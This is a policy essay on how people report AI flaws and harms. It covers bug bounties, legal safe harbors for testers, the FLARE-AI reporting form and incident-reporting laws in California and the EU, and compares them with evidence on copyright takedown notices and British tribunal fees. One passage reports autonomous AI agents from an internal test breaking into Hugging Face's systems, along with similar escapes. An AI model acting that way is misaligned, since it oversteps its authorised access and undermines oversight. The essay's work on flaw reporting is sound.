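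For AI systems, finding flaws may still be the bottleneck. Sprague says the number of HackerOne programmes that cover AI products doubled in two years, and valid reports of AI flaws rose by 222% over the same period. Reports of misinformation, the category closest to the parent's complaint, rose by 455%. HackerOne did not give the starting numbers, which may have been small, but the growth suggests people will look for this kind of flaw when somebody pays them.

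A company could ask its chatbot thousands of questions about medication, but its staff might not think of the way a frightened 16-year-old would ask. A bounty could reach nurses, patients and former patients who would think of it. It would do less for the parent, who came across the advice by accident. A payment might persuade the parent to spend an evening documenting the conversation, but by then the chatbot would already have given the advice.

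## The case for legal protection and a shared reporting system

Bounties pay people to look for flaws, but many people have already found one and would report it without payment. They may keep quiet because the company could sue them or close their account, or because the flaw affects several companies that each have their own reporting form. Supporters of legal protection and shared reporting think these are the main obstacles to reporting AI flaws. They want to remove the legal risk for honest reporters and have a shared system handle as much of the remaining work as possible.

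Even a tiny legal risk can deter people from reporting. The parent in the earlier example stood to gain only $5 by filing a report. If the parent also ran a script that broke the chatbot's terms of service and faced a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5,000 legal bill, the expected cost would be $5, which would cancel the benefit. The company would give up very little by promising not to sue, since it would rarely sue such a person anyway. Filling out a separate form for each company is also wasteful, because the fifth company could learn just as much from a copy of the first form.

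### Three proposals

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports, broader company programmes with a research safe harbor, and a coordination centre. The paper's 34 authors include AI researchers, lawyers and security specialists. Longpre and Appel explain the proposals in a summary of the paper.

A standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it breaks, and include tags that help the company decide what to fix first. Testers would also follow rules of engagement, limits on how they test, such as leaving other users' data alone.

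Under the paper's proposal, every developer would run a disclosure programme that accepted safety problems as well as security ones. The parent's complaint would then clearly qualify, whereas OpenAI's bounty might reject it. Reporters could stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the company while it reproduced and fixed the flaw, which is hard to do through the plain email address many companies offer. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose staff helped write the paper, sell the kind of platform it recommends, so they would gain if developers followed its advice. But a company can promise not to sue reporters without buying anything.

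The coordination centre would handle flaws that affect many companies. A trick that gets dangerous medication advice out of one chatbot may work on several others, and a reporter cannot know which businesses have built products on the same model. The centre would pass the report to developers, the businesses that use their models, the sites that host the models and government agencies. It would tell the public only after a delay, because publishing the trick early would help people misuse it. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and help handle requests for more time. If 200 businesses each received one complaint, the centre could also notice a pattern that they would miss.

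### What a research safe harbor must contain

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains draft wording for two separate promises that companies could make, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

An American company could sue a tester under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Under the draft, the company promises to bring no claim under section 1201, to treat the research as authorised, and to waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sues the tester, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

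A company cannot promise researchers that prosecutors won't charge them. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For example, measuring how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice is not obviously security research. Clearly protecting such work would take a new policy or a law.

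Even a company that never sues testers can close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

The draft offers two remedies. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, which would stop companies from favouring friendly ones. The approving body would have to vet the researchers and take responsibility for any misuse by those it approved. Alternatively, the company could run an open appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Researchers might lose access while they waited, but people without university backing could use the process. For the parent, an appeal would be the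 only realistic remedy.

Testers keep their protection only if they stay within the programme's scope, avoid harming users, report promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want safe harbors to depend on good practice and to avoid a "liability gap", which here would mean harm that nobody is liable for. A tester who tricks a chatbot into revealing other customers' conversations and then posts them online should still be liable.

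The timing of legal protection matters for amateurs. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* recommends protecting all good-faith research by default, without requiring anyone to accept terms first. The parent would probably test the chatbot before reading any rules, and protection that began only when the parent filed the report might not cover those tests.

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a report could decide afterwards that the tester had not acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. HackerOne agrees that a company should not decide alone, and adds that companies should not be able to withdraw the protection retroactively.

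HackerOne's answer to a deadlock is weaker. It advises the two sides to look to best practices but names nobody to settle the dispute. A court would presumably decide, and an innocent tester would have to pay a lawyer. An independent umpire would cost the tester much less, especially if the company paid.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers, although OpenAI had widened its safe harbor after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. New programmes on its platform automatically get its older safe harbor for security research, but they have to opt in to the AI one.

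A promise from one company covers only its own systems. If the parent's chatbot belonged to a tutoring company and ran on a large developer's model, a tester might need promises from both. Some company rules could also conflict with the use of a coordination centre. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop described it, asked researchers not to share details of a vulnerability with third parties without notice from the company. A tester who tried to help by sending the same report to Anthropic and four competitors might break that rule.

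### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is the most developed attempt at the shared form. Longpre and colleagues built it after surveying 12 reporting systems, which belong to AI companies, public databases or security bodies. The security bodies include the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies deal with security flaws they have in common. The table compares FLARE-AI with seven of the 12.

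| Form | What it covers | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content | Safety incidents in OpenAI systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
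| MITRE | All incidents, any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Flaws and incidents, any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Flaws and incidents, any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Most of the forms are short enough on their own, but the burden comes from having to fill out several. Someone who wanted to report the same security flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and the AI Incident Database would have to complete at least 37 required fields on five forms.

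Finding the right form is also hard. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and the security bodies were even less well known. Some kinds of flaw fit more than one of OpenAI's channels. Google sorts one type of attack into four categories and accepts only three of them in its bounty. The survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a reporter who tells one company cannot assume the others will hear.

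FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual images of children, real or synthetic?

Answering yes to the last question stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Only one of the 12 surveyed systems gave any guidance on this. The other two answers determine the type of report and which questions appear next. The parent would answer no to both and skip the fields about attackers.

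Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can fill in up to 30. People who don't know which model they were using can choose "unknown", and contact details are optional. The website turns the answers into a machine-readable file, suggests recipients and sends the report to those the reporter selects from dozens of companies, agencies and databases. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves, without leaving a copy on the server.

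Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report. Longpre and colleagues leave that for future research, along with its effect on how fast receivers sort reports. They had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found, then fixed the problems the researchers ran into, such as confusing terms. That is good evidence of how the form works for experts, but much less evidence of how a worried parent would cope, because the 49 people consulted came from companies, universities, databases and similar organisations.

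On Ofcom's mock video site, a more visible button led more people to report, which gives some reason for optimism. But Ofcom put its button next to the harmful clip, whereas FLARE-AI is a separate website that a parent would first have to find. A chatbot company could probably do more for reporting by placing a link to FLARE-AI below every answer.

The form also does not require anyone to act on a report. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it, but a developer can ignore a FLARE-AI report as easily as one sent by email.

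### Public channels in law

Governments can require companies to report incidents and can receive reports themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three American states with incident-reporting laws for the most advanced AI. California's law, SB 53, also lets the public report incidents.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must run a reporting channel for "critical safety incidents", according to the law's text on CounselStack, a legal database. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The portal is open, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center invites developers and members of the public to file reports confidentially.

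A report only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last two are difficult for a member of the public, who has to apply a legal definition and may not know what happened inside the company.

The definition is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a few other events, such as a developer losing control of a model that then kills or injures someone. The parent's complaint does not come close to qualifying. Even if Sam Nelson's parents are right about the chatbot's advice, his death probably would not count, because a chatbot that gives terrible advice is not out of its developer's control in the sense the law means.

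The Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Its first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will cover only incidents that the Office has reviewed, so it will leave out any reports from the public that staff do not review.

Several AI security incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 did not have to be reported under California's AI safety law. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and came from an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for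 reporting. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for stronger rules.

Hugging Face could describe the attack, but only OpenAI could confirm where it came from. Outsiders who report AI harms will often be unable to confirm the source, which is a good argument for requiring companies to report as well as inviting the public to.

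In November 2026 California's government recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the proposal is not yet law. The state must also decide how to sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the early choices that will shape the system for years. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up but contains no safe harbor for outside testers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees.

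The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 73 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. But in July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the main high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 73 itself is not delayed, but the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until then. Even after that date, a general-purpose chatbot would often fall outside the list.

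A voluntary Code of Practice covers the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report serious incidents, and must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and databases. They have between 2 and 15 days to tell the authorities, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem. This moves some of the work of finding harm from the public to the company, though only for serious incidents.

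Article 85 of the AI Act also lets anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act complain to the national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not promise the person an answer. It is not enough to show that a chatbot did something harmful. The complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and bad medication advice, for example, may not be one.

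The right became more useful on 2 December 2026, when the EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. A European victim can now complain about the tool itself, not just about individual images as under the American Take It Down Act.

### Would easier filing bring a flood?

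People who have run bug bounties will worry about a website that sends one report to dozens of recipients. If somebody spends two minutes on an invalid report and sends it to ten companies, and each company needs 90 minutes to reject it, the companies spend 15 hours in total. A coordination centre that checked the report once would need only 90 minutes. FLARE-AI pools the paperwork but leaves each recipient to do its own checking, so without such a centre it could increase the total time spent sorting reports.

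Supporters reply that a well-structured report takes less time to check. A company that receives 1,000 reports a year and spends 90 minutes on each needs 1,500 hours. If an easier form tripled the number of reports but better information cut the time for each to 30 minutes, the total would stay the same, and the company would probably learn about more real flaws. Nobody has published before-and-after figures for the number of reports or the time they take, so it is unclear whether a form can achieve this.

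The evidence for the reply comes mostly from what recipients of reports say they need. Companies and people who run databases told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted files that software can read and sort. The most promising detail is a session identifier, an optional field in FLARE-AI that lets a company find the conversation in its records. Staff could then see within minutes that a rival had forged a screenshot, or that the teenager had asked for a scene in a story. If a single question triggers the flaw, software could submit it 100 times before an employee opens the report.

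The evidence against it comes from curl, which received worthless reports through HackerOne even though HackerOne also has a submission form. A language model can fill in six fields as easily as it can write an essay. Structure therefore helps most when software can check the answers. Software can check whether a session identifier matches a conversation, for example, but a field labelled "describe the impact" will accept any fluent nonsense.

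Bounty platforms' safeguards are also harder to apply here. Identity checks, reputation scores and caps all depend on knowing who filed a report, and FLARE-AI lets people remain anonymous. Security researchers who tried it warned that reports differing only slightly in wording could overwhelm the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Such software would be worth building even if that didn't happen, since duplicate complaints about a chatbot are useful evidence.

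The shared channels seem to receive few reports for now. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is about one a day for the whole AI industry, and curl alone now receives more reports than that. The comparison is rough, since the database counts only the incidents its editors accept. FLARE-AI pays nothing, so it should attract fewer people hoping for a payout than a bounty does, although curl kept receiving a flood of reports after it stopped paying rewards.

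A large developer could answer much of the question within a few months. It could randomly give half its users a short form that attached the conversation automatically, leave the other half with the existing form, and count the valid reports each form produced and the staff hours each required.

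## Does free filing produce bad reports? Studies of copyright notices

Nobody has measured how an easy, free form affects reports of AI harm, but American copyright owners have been able to file takedown notices without a fee since 1998. Legal scholars have read thousands of these notices to check whether they were valid. They found many invalid ones, from both professionals and amateurs, though the share depends heavily on what a researcher counts as invalid.

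Most of this evidence comes from Lumen, a public archive once called Chilling Effects. Google and a few other companies send it copies of the notices they receive. One notice can contain thousands of requests, each to remove a single link or file. Google's search engine received fewer than 100 requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Communications of the ACM. Filing was free in both years, so the price can't explain the increase. Copyright owners had begun to use software that finds suspected copies and sends requests automatically, and in 2011 Google began to let approved senders submit them in bulk.

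### Notices from the years before automation

In the first large study, published in 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter read all 876 notices that the archive had received between January 2002 and August 2005. About 30% raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself. Some senders claimed material that copyright barely protects. Others ignored a possible defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, for example to criticise or teach. Nearly 10% of the notices lacked information that the law requires.

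Of the notices sent to Google, 57% came from businesses "targeting apparent competitors", according to the researchers quoted in Copycense (2005). This figure doesn't measure abuse, because a shop whose product descriptions have been copied will often find them on a competitor's site and has every right to complain. But a business also gains when a competitor disappears from search results, whether or not the competitor copied anything, and the motive is rarely clear from the notice.

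The law professor Goldman (2005) cautioned in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter* that Google had supplied most of the notices in the study and that nobody knew how often companies complied with them. Goldman was also surprised that so few notices broke the formal rules.

### Requests sent by software

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, returned to the archive after automated notices had become the norm. They surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online companies and notice senders. They then drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from the more than 108 million that the archive had received between May and October 2013. The researchers and a team of law students compared each request with the material it targeted, if that material was still online. They studied requests to Google's image search separately,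 because individuals and small firms sent most of those.

All the requests in the main sample appeared to be automated. Agents working for copyright owners sent 92% of them, and more than two thirds targeted file-sharing sites, where infringement is common.

In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material was clearly not the work the sender was complaining about. A request about the singer Usher pointed to a film called *The House of Usher*, and one about the television series *Girls* pointed to an episode of *New Girl*. Across the whole archive, that rate implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in six months, with a range of 2 to 7 million after allowing for the margin of error.

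A much larger share, 28.4%, raised questions that would need a closer check. The most common problem was a link to a page listing many works, which left the receiver to guess which one the sender meant. The table compares this sample with the image search requests, excluding those from one person who sent more than half of them.

| | Automated sample | Image search, without the most prolific sender |
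|---|---|---|
| Requests checked | 1,826 | about 816 |
| Any question about validity | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Required information missing or unclear | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint not really about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Doubt about who owns the copyright | Very few | 6.1% |

The figures for the automated sample are probably too low. In 26% of cases the researchers could not examine the targeted material, usually because it was gone, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else looked wrong. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some rejected requests from the archive. A later, peer-reviewed version put the questionable share at 31%, according to Copyright Evidence Wiki's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*.

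Software still makes mistakes of this kind. Pixel Envy's *Automated Copyright Takedown Requests Are the Bane of the Civilized Web* discusses a news report about companies that send copyright notices for people who sell their own videos and pictures on OnlyFans. Some of these companies use automated tools that flag unrelated pages, which Google then removes from its results.

### How bad is a questionable request?

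Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that newspapers reported the 28.4% as meaning nearly a third of requests were bad. The post notes that Google partly funded the research and received nearly all the notices. It also criticizes the researchers for grouping clerical errors with abuse, and disputes their fair use test, which flagged remixes and cover versions even though people usually need permission to make them.

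Urban and colleagues conceded much of this. They disclosed Google's gift and said that no funder had shaped the work or seen the results before publication. They warned against extending the findings to notices in general, since 99.4% of the notices in the archive had gone to Google. They had not done a full fair use analysis, and they described the 28.4% as requests that would benefit from human review.

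For Google's automated requests, 4.2% is a cautious estimate of clear mistakes, while the 28.4% must include some requests that a full check would find valid. But the clerical slips matter more than the post suggests. If a link leads to a page listing 40 works, the receiver has to work out which one the sender meant or remove them all. Even when the sender is honest, this makes extra work for the receiver or removes other people's lawful material.

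The post also discusses why Google was granting 97.5% of requests when so many were questionable. One answer is that companies have good reason to remove doubtful material too. Joe Karaganis, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that Google probably removes too much. If the 97.5% rate applied to the sample, Google refused at most 2.5 of every 100 requests and so granted more than nine tenths of the questionable ones.

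### Mistakes that a simple check would catch

Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, used software to examine about 3.3 million notices sent to Google from 2011 to 2015. Software cannot easily judge a copyright claim, so Seng mostly counted missing information. In 5.5% of the notices, at least one complaint did not describe the copyrighted work, and in 9.8% at least one complaint gave no link to remove. This count is strict, because a notice may contain hundreds of complaints and a single faulty one is enough to include it. Of the individual complaints, 3.7% lacked a description and 5.5% lacked a link.

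Amateurs were not the main cause. In 2015 Google's approved bulk senders accounted for 98% of the complaints without a link. These senders all filed for free with the same company, yet their records varied enormously:

- BPI, the British record industry's association, left out the link in 6% of its 46 million complaints.
- Stichting BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group, left it out in 0.2% of nearly 2 million.
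- APCM Mexico, another anti-piracy group, left it out in 61.5% of about 257,000.

Free filing therefore does not produce any particular error rate. Some of the empty complaints may come from careful senders, who can check their links and delete the doubtful ones but forget to delete the complaint that contained them. Seng thinks a small change to the senders' software would fix the problem. Errors in the signatures and sworn statements, which Google's online form prompts people to supply, affected only about 0.02% of notices in the earlier years of the data.

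A few senders can also determine the average error rate. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren found that one sender sent 65% of the notices in their sample, according to Erickson and Kretschmer's review of the research. If that sender had fixed or broken its software, the error rate for the whole sample could have changed sharply with no change in the cost of filing.

### Why people did worse than machines

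Google's image search received only 33,409 requests in the six months that Urban and colleagues studied, and they checked a random sample of 1,732. Of these, 70.2% raised serious questions. One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, had sent 52.9% of the sample. She was mostly trying to remove forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, and none of her requests was a proper copyright complaint. Her large share reflects the thousands of requests she had sent, and a receiver has to deal with every request, although the Nova Southeastern post treats her share as a sign of a bad sample.

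Even without her notices, the questionable share was 36.8%, higher than in the automated sample. Some people wanted to remove photographs of themselves for privacy reasons, although the photographer usually owns the copyright. A French theme park wanted old pictures taken down because it had changed its branding. Several companies told the researchers that the best predictor of a poor notice was a first-time or occasional sender. According to an article published by the American Bar Association, small submitters to Google also made proportionately more errors.

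The gap between people and machines is less certain than the percentages suggest. The image search sample came from only 197 senders, seven of whom sent 78% of the requests, so a few different senders could have changed the result. The two groups also complained about different things, and it is easier to recognise a pirated film than to decide whether a news site may reproduce a photograph. The researchers also estimated that machines sent far more questionable requests in total, about 30 million compared with fewer than 24,000 in image search.

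If people do make more errors, the better explanation is what each sender stands to lose, not the fees or effort involved in filing. Neither group paid a fee, and automated requests took much less effort each. Clients can dismiss a professional agent, and receivers can withdraw its privileges. Google expelled two senders from its bulk programme for repeated inaccuracy. In 2013 Microsoft dropped an agent called leakID, which had accused Microsoft's own website of piracy in its notices. An occasional sender faces neither threat, may know little about copyright, and may use a copyright form because it is the most readily available way to pursue an unrelated dispute.

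Notices can be inaccurate even when money is at stake. More than one agent kept asking Google to remove links to file-sharing sites that had closed the year before, and one of them, MarkMonitor, sent more than 57,000 of these requests. An agent's client may not notice these errors, and the agent pays nothing for them. Urban and colleagues suggest that copyright owners demand minimum standards of accuracy when they choose an agent.

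The effort of filing did not deter Ella Miller either. She submitted more than 10,000 forms across all of Google's services in six months, about 55 a day, containing nearly a million requests. She may have had a real grievance that copyright law could not settle. One company in the interviews had a similar problem with users who filed copyright complaints over personal disputes, and a form with clear guidance on what counted as infringement greatly reduced these complaints. Other companies refused to offer a form because they feared receiving too many notices. Among the companies that had introduced one, a few received more notices afterwards and others saw no change.

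### Rivals, critics and extortion

Few of the invalid notices in these studies were clearly abusive. Among the 1,826 automated requests, only one was apparently aimed at a competitor. About 6% of the image search requests, again excluding Miller, concerned product photographs, typically on the site of a business in the same trade. Some of those may have been sincere. Seng cites an industry representative's claim that 5% to 10% of notices are fraudulent, but the representative offered no evidence.

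Even a small share of abusive notices can do serious harm, because the sender chooses the target. Nearly every company that Urban and colleagues interviewed had stories of people using notices to harass competitors, settle personal disputes or silence critics. According to Managing IP's *Google reveals 11,348% increase in copyright takedown requests*, Google refused a company's request to remove an employee's blog posts about unfair treatment. It also refused a request from a driving school that accused a competitor of copying an alphabetical list of cities. Seng describes someone who posed as the film industry's trade association and asked Google to remove thousands of links, including the association's own website.

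Less careful recipients might have complied. Erickson and Kretschmer describe a 2004 experiment in which researchers posted lawful material on web pages and then complained about it. The service providers removed the material in nearly all cases. Four of the companies in the 2016 interviews said they granted every request.

Extortionists also rely on platforms' readiness to remove material after a notice. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady of Nebraska, alleging that he had sent false notices against people who made videos about the game *Minecraft* and demanded money to withdraw the notices. YouTube can close an account after repeated copyright complaints, so the video makers stood to lose their channels. Brady settled for $25,000 and apologised.

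Google brought a larger case in California in 2023. It alleged that two men had used at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to remove competitors from its search results. Both lawsuits came from companies with plenty of lawyers and a lasting interest in protecting their systems. The owner of a small website that vanished from search for a week would rarely find it worthwhile to sue.

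### Why the accused rarely object

Only one of the companies and copyright owners in the 2016 interviews reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including large services that handled thousands of notices.

One copyright owner sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two concerned the owner's mistakes, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that probably never expected to face an American court. If 4.2% of the notices had named the wrong work, as in the automated sample, about 380 people would have had good grounds to object.

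Some of that silence may come from website owners who never learn that a search engine has removed a link to their site, because the law does not require the search engine to tell them. People who did infringe also have good reason to keep quiet, and according to the Nova Southeastern post, uploading the material again is easier than contesting its removal. But the companies told Urban and colleagues that many users were afraid because the notices sounded threatening.

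One company described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed copyright complaints about their former wives' pictures, hoping a counter-notice would reveal where the women lived. The researchers heard such accounts only from the companies and did not interview anyone whose material was taken down, so the study cannot show how often fear, rather than guilt or ignorance, stops people from filing counter-notices.

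A laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec suggests that incentives alone can produce much of this pattern. Erickson and Kretschmer report that participants who played service providers removed too much, and those who played creators tended not to dispute the decisions. When the experimenters added an independent way to settle disputes, providers made fewer mistakes and creators earned more.

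### Punishing only those who knew

Section 512(f) penalizes knowing misrepresentation, but courts have read it narrowly. In Rossi (2004), a federal appeals court held that copyright owners need only sincerely believe that someone has infringed and do not have to investigate fully first.

In Lenz v. Universal, an appeals court ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. The duty is easy to satisfy because the owner only has to sincerely believe that the use is not fair, however unreasonable that belief is. Stephanie Lenz had posted a short home video of her children dancing to a Prince song, and Universal, which managed the song's copyright, had YouTube take it down. Lenz sent a counter-notice, got the video back and sued in 2007. The case settled in 2018.

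Courts have punished clear cases of abuse. In 2004 a court ruled against Diebold, a voting machine maker that had used copyright notices against people who published its internal emails. The judge said Diebold had tried to use the law "as a sword to suppress publication of embarrassing content". Diebold agreed to pay $125,000.

In 2015 another federal court ordered Nick Steiner, a spokesman for the British group Straight Pride UK, to pay about $25,000. Steiner had forced a student journalist to take down an interview with the group by claiming copyright in its answers. Most of the award was for lawyers' fees, and Steiner never appeared in court.

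Awards of this size deter only people who see a real chance of being sued. The rival in the earlier example expected to gain $249 from a false complaint against a competitor's chatbot. A $25,000 penalty would outweigh that gain only if the rival saw at least a 1 in 100 chance of paying it. The victim of a false notice must also prove actual losses, which a copyright owner suing for infringement does not have to do.

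Urban and colleagues recommend requiring senders to swear to the accuracy of the whole claim, a legal standard that is easier to prove than knowledge, and higher damages. The Nova Southeastern post objects that this would punish small copyright owners for clerical errors. Making penalties easier to impose would reach the careless agents who now pay nothing, but it would also frighten an individual photographer who is unsure what counts as fair use and is probably right to complain.

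### Copyright owners who never file

Urban and colleagues saw no sign in the image search data that individuals and small firms were unable to use the system. But that data includes only people who managed to send a request, not those who gave up before sending one, and the researchers did not interview small copyright owners.

Some copyright holders say that finding and reporting illegal copies is difficult. Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning composer, told Congress that she spends "countless hours" trying to remove illegal copies of her music, mostly without success. A trade group for independent music companies said that its smaller members could not afford to monitor the internet widely. The filmmaker Ellen Seidler, whom the Nova Southeastern post quotes, described trying to report a pirated film on Google's file-storage service. The form rejected the address in her browser, and she had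 to search through menus for a different one.

Seng found similar frustration among people who finished the form. When it asked for a link, one wrote, "I don't know what in hell this means". Seng could count that complaint as defective, but could not count people who were equally confused and closed the page without submitting anything.

To find the people who wanted to complain and gave up, researchers would have to ask copyright owners directly, including those who have never sent a notice. Searching for unreported infringing copies would not identify them, because some owners leave copies up on purpose. Erickson and Kretschmer cite research by Paul Heald, who found 77% of a sample of older copyrighted songs on YouTube, a much larger share than that of old bestselling books still available. They suggest that some owners may tolerate copies of works they would not bother to sell themselves.

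## Do fees stop bad complaints or good ones?

Copyright notices were free throughout the years scholars studied, so nobody can compare them with notices that cost money. Employment tribunals in Great Britain allow a comparison between free and paid claims. They decide disputes between workers and employers over matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Until 29 July 2013 anyone could file a claim for free. For the next four years, the government charged up to £1,200 a claim.

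In the model of the researcher, the speculator and the parent, a fee turns away people with little to gain, whether or not they are right. Ministers, by contrast, hoped that fees would discourage weak claims.

### Tribunal fees in Great Britain

Simple claims, such as those for unpaid wages, cost £160 to file and £230 for a hearing, £390 in total. Complex claims, such as unfair dismissal and discrimination, cost £250 to file and £950 for a hearing. A tribunal could order a losing employer to repay the fee, so on paper the fee worked much like a deposit. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017), a summary of the ruling that ended the fees, lists the government's three aims as moving part of the cost from taxpayers to users, encouraging early settlement and deterring claims without merit.

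Claims by individuals fell from about 54,000 in the year to June 2013 to about 17,000 in the year to September 2015, a drop of 68%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017). The ministry estimated that an improving economy would have cut claims by only about 8%.

Another reform overlapped with the fees. In April 2014 Acas, a public body that helps to settle workplace disputes, opened a free conciliation service, and from May most workers had to contact it before filing a claim. But the service cannot explain all of the drop. Claims were 66% lower in the first full year that the ministry examined, October 2013 to September 2014, and the service opened halfway through that year. Even if it had stopped every claim from then on, the year's total would have fallen by only about half.

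The size of the fall surprised the government, which had assumed that every £100 in fees would cut claims by 1% to 5%. At 5%, a £390 fee would have stopped about a fifth of simple claims, but they fell by 72%. Complex claims cost three times as much to pursue but fell by less, 64%. That makes sense if people compare the fee with what they might win, since complex claims tend to be worth more.

### Did the weak claims go?

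| | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Claims by individuals, per year | about 54,000 | about 17,000 |
| Share of complaints that succeeded | 16% | 13% |
| Successful race discrimination claims that won less than £3,000 | 34% | 8% |
| Median award in successful race discrimination claims | £4,831 | £13,760 |

If the fees had mainly stopped weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. Instead, the share fell from 16% in June 2013 to 12% in January 2014, and was still only 13% in September 2015.

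The ministry saw no significant change, because the share of complaints that failed had already been rising before the fees began. But the Supreme Court pointed out that success rates had been consistently lower since the fees were introduced. The government accepted that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead, according to the judgment in Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017). Neither reading supports the idea that the fees deterred weak complaints more than strong ones.

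The success rate is an imperfect measure of complaint quality. More than half of complaints ended in a settlement or withdrawal, and those could have been strong or weak. Complaints also took 27 weeks on average to conclude, so some of the figures from soon after fees began may include complaints that people had filed for free.

The fees very likely stopped more than weak claims. In October 2012 only about 20% of complaints failed, so stopping only losing cases could have removed roughly 20 claims in every 100. The economy might have removed another 8. In fact 68 disappeared, which leaves about 40 that would otherwise have ended in a win, a settlement or a withdrawal. Some of the withdrawn claims may have been weak, and some workers settled through Acas instead, but these are very unlikely to account for all of them.

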